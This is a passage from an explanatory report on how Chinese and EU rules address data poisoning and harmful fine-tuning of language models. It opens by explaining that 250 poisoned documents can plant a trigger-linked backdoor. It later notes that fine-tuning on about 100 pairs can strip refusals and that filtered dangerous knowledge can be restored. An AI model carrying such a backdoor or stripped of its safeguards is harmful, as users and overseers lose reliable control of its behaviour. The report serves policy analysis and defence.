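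The 250 poisoned documents worked because they all taught the same unusual response to the same trigger. Any other 250 harmful documents wouldn't necessarily corrupt a model, since ordinary web text contains many more than that. A company looking for this kind of attack should search for patterns repeated across documents, which it can't detect by measuring the percentage of harmful content.

### What the EU requires

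The EU's AI Act relies more on disclosure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must document their training data for the authorities and for developers who build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models can avoid most of the documentation, but they still need the policy and the summary.

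Providers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce serious risks, even if the model is open-source. None of these duties sets a maximum share of harmful content or a minimum sample. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include requirements for data quality, to December 2027 and August 2028.

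Someone who modifies a general-purpose model usually doesn't take on a provider's duties. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, they do so only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Even then, they have to document only the changes and the new training data. The guidelines also give fixed thresholds for people who can't know how much computing the original took, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

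Harmful fine-tuning falls far below that limit. The computing needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. Even O'Brien and colleagues' long attempt to restore dangerous knowledge to their filtered models used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, or roughly 1/600 of the limit. Fine-tuning on 100 pairs to remove refusals takes much less computing.

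### Attackers outside the rules

Both systems apply mainly when someone offers a model or service to others. A company that does so is identifiable and needs the authorities' permission, or at least their tolerance. Chinese inspectors can ask it to explain the sources of its training data, and can order it to suspend the service if it refuses to correct a serious violation. Someone who trains a downloaded model at home submits no filing and runs no service that inspectors could suspend, so nobody checks the data. Other laws may still punish what that person does with the answers.

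Even with companies, regulators can see some violations more easily than others. The Chinese penalties that Mills describes were for apps that broke labelling rules. An inspector can check labelling by using the app, but depends on the company's records and cooperation to check training data.

China has begun to address people who download models. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released in September, sets out prohibited conduct in downloading and using open-source models, according to an interview on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The framework is guidance rather than binding law.

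The rules are more useful against an attacker who wants to corrupt someone else's model. That attacker has to get the data into a company's training set, and source checks, filters and records may stop it or help trace it later.
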